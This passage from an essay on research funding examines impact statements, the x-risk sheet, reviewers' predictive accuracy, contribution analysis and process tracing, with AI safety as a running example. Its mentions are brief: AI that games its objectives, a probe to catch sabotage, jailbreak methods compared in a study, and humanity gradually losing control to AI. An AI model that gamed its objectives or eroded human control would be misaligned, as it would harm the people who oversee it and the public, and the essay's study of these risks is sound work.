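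Toomey and colleagues cite interviews with 40 academics whose past impact had scored highly in Britain's national research assessment. None described finishing the research and then looking for people who might want it. This is evidence against the usual plan, in which dissemination comes last, but not against planning itself, because a researcher could plan to involve users from the start.

### A compulsory statement that hardly counted

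In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS received more than 9,000 papers and required each to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences for society. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns, but the conference would not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, so authors had little reason to write a good statement.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and the shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

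About 10% of papers in effect opted out of giving a statement, which NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. So most theorists wrote something even though they could have opted out in a sentence. But the researchers counted anything longer than 60 words as an attempt, so the figure doesn't show that the attempts were thoughtful.

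Authors also preferred to discuss benefits. On average, statements used synonyms for "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues call this measure crude. In a separate survey of NeurIPS authors, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, just under half had spent less than one, and 16% had sought outside help. Some supporters of the requirement said the thinking it prompted was the most valuable part.

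After a year, NeurIPS stopped requiring authors to discuss negative impacts, though it still encouraged them to. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, announced a list of questions on reproducibility, ethics and social impact. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found a discussion of negative impacts in only 32.9% of the 2021 papers. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact" and may have missed some discussions, although they found none in the dozen remaining papers they read. Many authors probably wrote a statement in 2020 only because they had to.

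Authors who still wrote an impact statement did not always engage with the question. Liu and colleagues read 231 of the 2021 statements closely. In 36%, authors discussed positive impacts, although NeurIPS had asked about negative ones. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 11%, and had put one into practice in about 2%.

The checklist is still in use. The theoretical paper *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026) included the answer that its authors were "not aware of a direct path" from their work to any specific benefit or harm. That answer gives readers little information, but it was quick to write and is not misleading.

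ICML, another large machine-learning conference, also uses impact statements. Its template includes a sentence saying that the work has many potential consequences but none that need highlighting, and in many cases authors may copy it word for word. *Tool-Genesis* (2026) has the template's instructions where its impact statement should be.

Checklists don't necessarily make authors more careful. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 checklist answers from papers at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. It reports that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work and that 6% of checklists contained contradictory answers. When authors answered "no" to a question and had to give a reason, about 45% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. Jinnath and Zhao call these answers poor or made in bad faith, but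 a short answer such as "not applicable to our work" can be true. The answers about potential risks are better evidence of carelessness, because some authors cited a limitations section that discussed only technical details.

### Requiring a statement and scoring it

The British and NeurIPS requirements seem to have caused different problems. British academics, who were competing for money, described exaggeration, while NeurIPS authors, whose papers did not depend on the statement, often wrote very little. You would expect this if scoring encourages people to oversell their work and an unenforced requirement encourages them to do the minimum.

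This comparison is imperfect because the British councils mainly asked about benefits while NeurIPS also asked about harms, and because academics who exaggerate in interviews about grants might write dull statements for a conference. A better test would give all applicants the same form and tell half of them that reviewers will not see it. The exaggeration should largely disappear in that half if scoring caused it.

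Scoring impact statements can do more harm than only requiring them. If each of the 9,000 NeurIPS statements took an hour, together they took about five years of one person's full-time work, which is very little compared with the time spent on the papers. A vague statement that nobody uses does no other direct damage, though it may teach researchers to treat the subject as a formality. But scoring can change which research gets funded. If reviewers prefer quick commercial benefits, a good theoretical project may lose its grant to a worse one that promises them.

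Funders can require a satisfactory impact statement without ranking applications by it. The British council for environmental science required an acceptable impact plan but left impact out of its ranking. When EPSRC's panels found a plan unsatisfactory, EPSRC used to send it back before funding the project. An applicant at that stage has already won on scientific merit, so they have less to gain from exaggerating, but they still have to produce a plan.

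Conferences can also ask reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible negative impacts, as ICML does in its 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). This should help if authors believe they will be rewarded. They may not, because an earlier study of a language-technology checklist found that papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Careful authors may write better papers and also be able to answer "yes" more often, but other authors could still conclude that ticking "yes" improves their chances of acceptance.

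A form can be useful to people who aren't competing for anything. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) describes 15 industry researchers who tried a template for thinking about the negative effects of their work. Eleven said it added value to the research process, and 12 said it had convinced them, or convinced them further, to consider such effects. The sample is small and these are the participants' own opinions, so the study doesn't show that anyone's research became safer.

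### The x-risk sheet

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed the x-risk sheet, a form designed for existential risk. It has 15 questions, some with written answers and others with a box to tick. The form produces no score, and they warn that no single answer settles whether a project is relevant.

They included completed sheets for five papers. One of these papers introduced a form of adversarial training, which makes an image classifier more reliable by training it on images that an attacker has slightly altered to fool it. The table gives the questions and answers in shortened form.

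| Question | Answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|
| 1. How should the work reduce existential risk? | An advanced AI may exploit flaws in its objective as an attacker would, so similar training could make objectives harder to exploit |
| 2. Which hazards, vulnerabilities or failures does it directly affect? | Badly specified objectives, AI that games them, and AI that aggressively carries out the wrong routine |
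| 3. Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly or diffusely? | Layered defences, the cost of safety features, the integrity of monitoring tools, safety culture |
| 4. In what future scenario could it prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life? | An AI with power over people's lives finds a harmful way to score well on its objective |
| 5. Are the findings fragile, for example because they rest on strong assumptions? | Not ticked |
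| 6. Is it implausible that any practical system could greatly outperform humans at this task? | Ticked |
| 7. Does the approach depend strongly on human experts or human reliability? | Not ticked |
| 8. Does it trade off strongly against capabilities or economic value? | Ticked |
| 9. How does it improve safety more than general capabilities? | It lowers accuracy on unaltered images and makes training more expensive |
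| 10. How could it speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer? | This paper does not, but related methods have improved language models |
| 11. Does it advance the usual tasks of capabilities research? | Not ticked |
| 12. Does it help with general goals such as prediction, reasoning or planning? | Not ticked |
| 13. Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict skill at this task? | Not ticked |
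| 14. Does it improve safety by improving other capabilities, or alongside them? | Not ticked |
| 15. What else is worth clarifying? | Most real-world image classifiers do not use the method because of its costs, but these may fall |

The most useful answers are about cost. A funder learns from the answers to questions 8, 9 and 15 that companies had mostly not adopted the method, and why. A simple impact story tends to leave this out. Hendrycks and Mazeika add in their notes that an approach with this problem may not be viable unless regulations require it.

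The first answer is less convincing because it assumes that a method for protecting image classifiers would also work for the objectives of a much more powerful AI. The full answer includes the caveat that the paper's way of measuring small changes to an image may not be relevant to objectives. The third answer gives four contributing factors but not how much the paper would change any of them.

#### Would forms increase safetywashing?

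A critic on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, compared the sheet to the safety questionnaires that psychology students had to complete before running a study. Most students did what they had already planned and hurriedly made the questionnaire fit. The critic thought that researchers could find some abstract way in which almost any AI paper might reduce existential risk, whether or not it really did.

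The critic's example was a paper on using AI to forecast events. According to its x-risk sheet, better forecasts could inform political leaders and help humanity cope with the turbulence AI may cause. The critic had worked on AI forecasting for about two years and stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. The critic expected that if such sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim their work helped.

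Woodside, who worked for Hendrycks and had written a series of essays with him on the same ideas, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires, but he thought conversations, blog posts and vague claims were easier to exploit. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers could still tell funders that their work was relevant to safety, and could change the story for each listener. A sheet gives everyone the same written claim to attack. Researchers who fill one in for a capabilities paper must also either admit that it advances capabilities or construct a strained argument that others can refute.

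The adversarial training sheet gives the critic some support. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote it for other researchers' paper about image classifiers and still managed to connect that paper to existential risk, so its own authors could surely have done the same.

The EMNLP checklists partly support Woodside's argument. Jinnath and Zhao could find contradictions and misleading references because the conference had published the authors' answers. But publishing them didn't stop authors from being careless, and most funders and readers won't analyse thousands of forms. Woodside's argument works only if somebody reads the sheets and authors suffer when their claims turn out to be poor. He recognised this himself, and hoped reviewers would challenge the answers and not just check that the boxes were filled in.

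The two also disagreed less than it seems about where to use the sheet. Woodside would worry if every conference required one, and suggested limiting it to papers that claim to be about AI safety or whose authors want AI safety money. This limit would avoid pushing other researchers into talking about safety. It wouldn't reduce the temptation for applicants for that money, so a funder who used the sheets would still have to avoid rewarding the most ambitious answers.

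### When a language model writes the story

Researchers had reasons to oversell their work before they could use AI to write about it. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) describes how competition for attention encourages machine learning researchers to overstate their contributions. ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, received more than 10,000 submissions for 2025 and close to 20,000 for 2026. Language models make overselling easier, because an applicant can produce a clear and confident impact statement in minutes.

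In the earlier example of 100 invented applications, researchers on 15 of the 20 good projects and 40 of the other 80 could give a plausible account. A project with an account then has a 27% chance of being good (15 out of 55), compared with 20% for all applications. If language models enable researchers on 19 of the good projects and 76 of the others to write one, that chance falls to 20% (19 out of 95), and the account no longer helps the funder identify good projects.

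The same change helps good projects, because a funder who rejects every project without an account would now lose only one of the 20 good ones instead of five. Researchers who have sound ideas but write poorly or work in a second language stand to gain most.

Real proposals could show whether writing with AI has weakened the link between a good application and good research. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) studies this using grants from the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health. It estimates how much of each abstract a language model wrote and relates that share to how different the project is from those the agency funded the year before, whether the proposal succeeded, and how many papers followed. Studying these outcomes together matters because AI might help an applicant win a grant without making the research better, or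 make proposals more alike without making them less successful.

Even with good data, a higher success rate among applicants who use AI would not prove that the AI caused it, because those applicants may differ from the ones who don't use it. Paper counts also don't measure whether anyone used the results or, for AI safety research, whether the work affected existential risk.

AI can help more with describing impact that has already happened. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes an agent that writes one-sentence summaries of what medical research has achieved outside academia. Its instructions treat a publication alone as background and call for evidence of the impact itself, such as a policy document or a patent. A reader can check such a summary against that evidence, however fluent it is, but an applicant describing a future benefit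 has no such document to cite.

Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count to stop authors giving empty answers. But an author can meet that minimum by using a language model, without thinking about the question. In the experiments on explanation, people noticed gaps in their understanding of a mechanism after trying to explain it themselves. So an applicant who asks a model to write the explanation may never notice a missing step, and polished prose can make it harder for a reviewer to notice too.

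## How well reviewers predict which research will succeed

Polished writing would matter less if reviewers could judge the quality of research however well it was written up. A funder who ranks projects by their impact stories assumes that reviewers can do this, at least roughly.

The correlation r between reviewers' scores and projects' later success measures how well reviewers predict success. It is 0 if the scores don't help and 1 if they predict perfectly. If scores and success both follow bell curves, choosing the project with the highest score captures, on average, a fraction r of the gain from choosing the best project instead of one at random. With r = 0.2, a funder gets a fifth of that gain.

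Nobody has measured r for existential risk, because nobody observes the outcome. Researchers have instead measured how often reviewers agree, whether ideas turn out as well as their ratings predicted, and whether grant scores predict papers and patents.

### Do reviewers agree?

Reviewers who give the same proposal very different scores can't all be right, so disagreement limits how accurate they can be. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, examined 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The average correlation was 0.24 between two reviewers' scores for the same application and 0.38 between two funding panel members' scores.

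Suppose reviewers make independent errors and agree only because they all see something of the project's real quality. The average score of k reviewers then has a correlation with quality of

r = √(k × 0.24 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.24))

which is 0.49 for one reviewer and 0.70 for three. These figures are upper limits. Reviewers may also agree because they all like confident prose or distrust unfamiliar methods, which makes their scores more consistent without making them better predictions.

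Choosing different reviewers would probably not reduce disagreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Svege analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and attributed only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to reviewers' stable habits, such as harshness. Most of the variation was specific to the application or unexplained. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Svege expects clearer criteria and less ambiguous applications to bring only small improvements.

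AI safety researchers agree even less, at least when they judge quickly. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten of them to rate 135 safety proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers rated each proposal, each spending about six minutes on it before any discussion. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

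The researchers then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them. Overall, they agreed with researchers outside their pair 49% of the time, which was no improvement, but agreement reached 68% when a researcher reported strong confidence. When the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, agreement was 83%, though from fewer than 20 comparisons. So a grantmaker should probably ignore small differences in a reviewer's scores but take a difference seriously when it is large and the reviewer is confident.

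Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found it confusing, which clearer writing could fix. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. A well-written impact story might not resolve either of these kinds of disagreement.

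Baig and colleagues measured how much researchers agreed, not whether they picked successful projects, so even unanimous researchers could have preferred the worse project. The study is still directly relevant to existential risk research because its participants are the kind of people who review proposals in that field.

### When researchers carry out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether good proposals become good research. It started with ideas from an earlier study in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Human experts had written some of the ideas and an AI system had written the rest, and expert reviewers had rated them all as proposals.

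The team randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the papers without knowing whether a person or an AI system had thought of the idea. The table shows the average scores out of ten and the correlation between an idea's scores before and after the experiments.

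| Rating | Human ideas: before → after | Correlation | AI ideas: before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas clearly better as proposals, but the ideas lost that whole advantage once people had tried them. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the ideas current models produce. But it shows that reviewers can systematically overrate one group of proposals.

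The correlations, which matter more to a funder choosing among human applicants, are close to zero. But with only 19 human ideas, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. Different reviewers also scored the two stages, and their disagreements would lower the correlation even if the proposals were informative. The study is good evidence that reviewers' predictions aren't very accurate, but it doesn't show whether they are poor or fairly good.

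Some reviewers had given good scores because they assumed the experiments would work. The plan for one AI idea included ratings from native speakers and cultural experts, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a later reviewer counted this as a weakness. Researchers replaced a planned human evaluation in this way for six of the 24 AI ideas, though leaving those six out did not change the main result. Reviewers can just as easily give an impact story credit for a promise, because anyone can write that regulators will use a database.

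Si and colleagues measured the opinions of reviewers who had seen the results, and did not track whether anyone used the research. All the ideas were prompting techniques that one person could test within three months. Nobody carried out their own idea, so the study leaves out the applicant's skill, which funders normally consider. Predicting effects on existential risk should be harder, since a project must first produce a result and then change what other people do. But reviewers might be better at recognising an important problem than at guessing whether a method will solve it, and this study did not test that.

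### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test that doesn't depend on opinions about quality. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, they took pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked 25 experts which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each pair, all in a field they knew. The majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%.

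The experts also agreed with each other less than it first appears. Experts sided with the majority of their group 75% of the time on average, but each person's vote helps decide the majority, so even five people tossing coins would side with their own majority 69% of the time.

Because the experts judged only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could be as high as about 63%. They spent nine minutes on average per judgement, and Wen and colleagues describe the pairs as a challenging part of their test set. Accuracy rises to 60% if the team picks the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers, but a funder can't choose reviewers this way. Mathematically complex ideas that turned out to be ineffective also misled some experts, so an impressive technical impact story may mislead reviewers too.

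A language model trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Untrained models did no better than chance. So the descriptions contained some information about which idea would win, and the experts mostly failed to use it. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, the trained model got 21 right, which could be luck.

More recent models can predict results with less help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five models the code for a machine-learning system, its current score and a proposed change, and asked for the new score. Across 269 changes, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. Its predictions correlated at 0.70 with the real results, so by the rule above, the change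 it ranked highest would capture about 70% of the possible gain. Half of the changes were meant to make the score worse, which probably made the direction easier to guess. All five models underestimated the largest effects, which are the ones funders most want to find.

Models do less well when they have to choose a worthwhile question. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents read recent papers, propose five small experiments each and rank them. Another AI then attempted every experiment, and three AI auditors judged the results. The experiment an agent ranked first was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. Agents had also set a threshold for each result, and they tended to favour experiments that were likelier to pass, with 47% of first choices passing compared with 29% of last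 choices. When fresh copies of the models ranked the same proposals, their first choices went beyond the paper in unexpected ways less often than random picks would have. No humans took part, so the study can't show whether human reviewers are more adventurous.

Other evidence is kinder to human judgement. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people who read a packet of evidence answered 73% of yes/no questions about AI-related advances correctly. Many of the events had already happened, and the participants were told to skip any they recognised, so some may have half-remembered the answer. Human forecasts of study results contain useful information as well as systematic errors, according to research that Vivalt (2026) cites in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*

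These studies differ in how precise the question was and how much the forecaster knew. People and models both do better with a specific outcome, plenty of detail and feedback. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 human experts and 20 AI models designed a series of experiments, seeing each result before choosing the next. The best model matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. But the tasks were deliberately easy to check and gave quick results. A forecast that a new database will eventually lower the risk of extinction has a vague outcome, little relevant data and no feedback.

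### What grant scores predict

Grant agencies have much larger samples, and some of their evidence favours reviewers. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Danielle Li and Leila Agha, 2015) studied more than 130,000 projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar records and institutions, projects with review scores one standard deviation worse had, on average, 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer later patents, so reviewers knew something that the applicants' CVs did not show.

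Li and Agha could study only projects that had won funding, so they could not tell how the rejected ones would have done. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data for grants with scores in the best fifth, where most real funding decisions now fall, and found that the scores poorly predicted which grants were most productive. Both findings can be true, because reviewers may separate good proposals from mediocre ones fairly well but have little idea which of the good ones is best.

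The NIH has proposed reporting broad categories instead of exact scores. In *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, Marcum (2026) objects that one category would stretch from the 26th to the 50th percentile, so it would not distinguish an applicant who narrowly missed funding from one who needed to start again. Marcum also objects that staff might make up their own rankings without recording them. Publishing the scores with their margin of error would meet both objections and discourage people from reading too much into small differences.

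Reviewers also seem to penalise originality. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise. Because the assignment was random, the second result can't be explained by stricter reviewers getting more proposals in their own field.

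The experiment did not track what the projects went on to achieve, so the low scores may have been correct. Novel ideas may fail more often, and specialists may notice real flaws that others miss. But if specialists are generally stricter, their praise should count for more than the same praise from a generalist. This supports Open Philanthropy's decision to give weight to one specialist's enthusiasm for MIRI's logical induction result. It also means an agenda reviewed by specialists could lose out unfairly to one reviewed by outsiders.

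Li and Agha's results only partly apply to AI safety. NIH reviewers judge the whole application, including the method and the team, and usually work in a mature field where good research leads to papers that others cite. Citations to a safety paper show that researchers noticed it, but they could be citing it because it helps companies build more capable models.

### Funding people or projects

Some funders rely much less on project descriptions. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chooses biologists rather than projects, supports them for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with similar scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants for defined projects. The HHMI investigators produced about 40% more papers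 than expected from the comparison and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations, but they also had more flops.

This is some of the best evidence that a funder can do well without a detailed story for each project. But HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, and it gave them prestige and generous funding, so freedom may not explain the whole difference. The study also measured success by citations. HHMI can look at a biologist's earlier discoveries, whereas an AI safety researcher's record can show good papers or useful tools but not whether they lowered the risk of catastrophe. A researcher with more freedom could also drift away from safety more easily.

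### Basic research or defined problems

Asking for an impact story favours research aimed at a practical problem. Patents offer one way to test whether such research is more useful, which is a separate question from whether reviewers can rank it. In *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) linked NIH grants to patents over a 27-year period. The Scientist reported that the sample contained more than 365,000 grants, of which nearly 31,000 led directly to a patent. Many more produced papers that later patents cited. According to BioWorld, this was true of 35% of grants for disease-oriented research and 30% of the others.

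Knowing that a grant was aimed at a disease therefore didn't help much in predicting whether an inventor would use the results. A funder that supported only disease-oriented grants would have missed many useful ones in exchange for a slightly higher success rate.

The comparison is limited because even the NIH's basic research is about biology that might matter to medicine, which makes it closer to a practical purpose than number theory is. Patents are also a poor measure of benefit, since some are worthless and health can improve without them. Drug companies have a strong commercial reason to search the literature for useful discoveries. AI companies have the same reason to look for ways to improve their products, but less reason to look for a theorem implying that they should stop building them. Basic safety research may therefore need more help than basic biology to reach the people who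 could use it.

The policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argues the opposite in *Saving Science* (2016), rejecting the popular belief that scientists following their curiosity produce the technologies society needs. In his account, the US Department of Defense drove much of the progress in computers, jet engines and satellites by directing scientists towards solving specific problems. He argues that scientists left to themselves tend to be accountable only to other scientists, and that much of their work turns out to be unreliable. Sarewitz admires a breast cancer research programme in which patients' advocates helped decide what to fund and pressed scientists for results that would help patients.

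Sarewitz's argument depends on technology being a test of the science behind it. People who order an engine, for example, soon learn whether it runs, and so whether the science was any good. This is a plausible reason to direct research towards defined problems, but Sarewitz supports it with selected historical cases and does not compare success rates. The patent results are evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which naming a disease in the application is enough. They don't refute the full argument, which also requires a demanding customer who checks the results, because most disease-oriented grants don't have one.

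Sarewitz's argument applies less well to preventing existential catastrophe than to the steps before it. A general can see whether a missile hits its target, but a company that avoids a catastrophe usually can't tell which safety technique was responsible. At an earlier step, a developer that needs a probe to catch sabotage can test the probe on examples its designers have never seen and reject it if it fails. The argument therefore gives a funder a good reason to find a user who will test the research, and a weaker reason to favor the research with the most convincing story about preventing extinction.

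### How much weight a story should bear

Reviewers' accuracy falls with each step between what they can judge and what the funder cares about. As an invented example, their scores might correlate at 0.4 with whether a method works, which might correlate at 0.3 with how much the project lowers existential risk. If the scores contain no other information about that risk reduction, they correlate with it at 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12.

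A funder can correct for this by shrinking every score towards the average. With everything measured in standard deviations,

expected benefit = r × score

At r = 0.12, a project with an outstanding story, two standard deviations above average, should be expected to do only 0.24 standard deviations more good than an average project. If the funder also has a pilot result with a correlation of 0.3, and the pilot results are unrelated to the story scores, the two terms add up:

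expected benefit = 0.12 × story score + 0.3 × pilot score

A project with an average story and a pilot one standard deviation above average (0.30) then scores higher than one with an outstanding story and an average pilot (0.24). The real correlations are unknown, but for a distant outcome the evidence supports small correlations more than large ones.

A weak prediction can still be useful. If a funder supports the best-scored 10 of 100 projects and r is 0.2, those projects will on average be about 0.35 standard deviations better than the average project. That is a large benefit if the budget is many millions and the review takes a few days. AI developers already use imperfect predictions in this way. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a model predicted which of an AI agent's ideas were most promising before the agent ran them. This helped the agent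 achieve in about 15 hours what would otherwise have taken 24. The predictions were useful because the agent could try many ideas and quickly abandon the failures, which a funder with a few three-year grants can't do.

The weight given to a difference in scores should also depend on its size. On ARM Fund's scale of −5 to +5, an application at −2 should probably lose to one at +4. But if two applications fall on either side of the funding threshold, at 2.4 and 3.1, only because one manager found the second one's impact story more convincing, the evidence gives the fund almost no reason to think the second project will do more good.

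## Appraising a social theory of impact step by step

A funder who can't predict how far a project will lower existential risk can still check some of the steps that would have to come first. When research works through people and institutions, many of those steps are decisions. In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained the impact of such research in two stages. The research first produces assets, and someone later uses them to make an important decision well. That person might be a chief executive, a general or a diplomat. The asset might be a technical solution, a shared understanding of a risk, or an adviser the decision-maker trusts.

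### Products and preparation

Dafoe contrasted two views of what a funder gets from research. In the product model, research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. This model suits work like developing a vaccine, where people know from the start what they need. In the field-building model, most of the value comes from the researchers, who gain expertise, authority and contacts and who train others. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the written results, and thought the product model persisted partly because a compelling, concrete story helps win grants.

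The history of nuclear weapons shows why preparation might matter more than a plan. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But when governments tried to agree on international control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, technical details of the bomb and the personalities of a few officials. Nobody could have written a useful plan for this decades earlier, but an expert who understood the problem and had the trust of those officials could have adapted.

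The 80% figure is a guess. People can also use the field-building model to justify almost any project, because a team whose paper nobody used can still claim to have learned something. Dafoe's advice limits this problem a little, since he thought it might still be best to emphasise good research products because people gain expertise and authority by producing them. A funder can also ask which decision each asset is for. A project on verifying AI treaties could name the researchers who will be able to advise a foreign ministry, and the funder could check two years later whether any ministry has asked for their advice.

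### Contribution analysis

Suppose a ministry does ask, and later signs a treaty. The funder still has to work out whether the research made a difference. Evaluators of public programmes often have this problem, because they can't run an experiment on a decision that a government makes once. John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed contribution analysis for such cases. His 2008 ILAC brief, *Contribution Analysis*, sets out six steps that can be applied to the incident database.

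1. Choose a question that evidence can answer, and decide how sure the answer must be. "Did the database help persuade a regulator to adopt a rule?" is more suitable than "Did it lower existential risk?"
2. Write down the theory of change, with the assumptions and risks behind each link. One assumption is that regulators trust the reports. One risk is that companies report only trivial faults.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists on the results, the assumptions and anything else that might have influenced the regulator, such as a scandal.
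4. Put the story together and look for its weakest links.
5. Collect new evidence about those links, for instance by interviewing the officials who drafted the rule.
6. Revise the story, and return to the fourth step if it is still weak.

Mayne also separated results by how much control a programme has over them. The database team directly controls whether the database is online, directly influences the officials who use it, and only indirectly influences whether companies build safer systems. An evaluator can sometimes measure only an early result, if earlier research has shown that it leads to the later ones. For example, someone who runs a vaccination programme can count the vaccinations, because they are known to produce immunity. AI safety has few findings like this, so a funder can't assume that a regulator who reads a paper will make anyone safer.

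The full method is expensive. In *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, Nielsen and Lemire (2026) reviewed its development and called for quality standards. They quote two experienced evaluators who could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues". Another team they cite found the method useful for studying the intermediate effects of research on society. The method is better at establishing whether a project contributed than how much it contributed. A funder should therefore probably save it for large grants and apply it to the two or three links most likely to fail.

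### Four tests of evidence

Contribution analysis tells an evaluator where to look, but not how much a particular finding should count. Political scientists have a way of weighing evidence about single events, called process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests of a hypothesis:

- A straw-in-the-wind test makes the hypothesis a little more or less likely.
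- A hoop test is one that a true hypothesis should pass, so failing it nearly rules the hypothesis out.
- A smoking-gun test is hard to pass unless the hypothesis is true, so passing it is strong support, but failing it does little damage.
- A doubly decisive test settles the question either way.

Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2014), combined these tests with Mayne's method and explained them with Bayes' theorem:

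P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence. Evidence is strong when it is much more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

The hypothesis in the table is that the incident database helped persuade a regulator to adopt a rule. A funder initially gives this a 30% chance. All the numbers are invented.

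| Test | Evidence that would pass it | Chance of this evidence if the database helped | Chance if it did not | Belief after passing | Belief after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | An official who worked on the rule attended the database's launch | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | Officials had access to the database before drafting the rule | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | The first draft repeats an error found only in the database | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
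| Doubly decisive | Full minutes show that officials changed their minds because of the database | 95% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

In social science, a single test rarely settles a question, so an evaluator usually has to combine several weaker ones. The strength of a test depends on background knowledge. In the Sherlock Holmes story that Collier uses for teaching, a horse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. The knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse only if he had no innocent reason to carry it. Similarly, a regulator's citation of a database is good evidence that the database influenced a decision only if regulators don't add such citations after making up their minds.

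A grantee's own report of success is weak evidence for the same reason. Befani and Mayne point out that people with a stake in a project will probably praise it whether or not it worked.

Two explanations can also both be true. In Befani and Mayne's invented example, girls' test scores rise after their teachers receive training, but a garment factory that employed girls may also have closed, leaving them more time to study. An evaluator can rule out the closure as an explanation if the factory stayed open. But if it closed, both changes may have helped, so proving that one helped does not rule out the other.

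### A real agenda: gradual disempowerment

Research on gradual disempowerment is a good test for these methods because its impact depends heavily on what other people do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. People influence large institutions explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions need human labour and cooperation. If AI replaces people in most roles, their implicit influence disappears and their explicit influence weakens.

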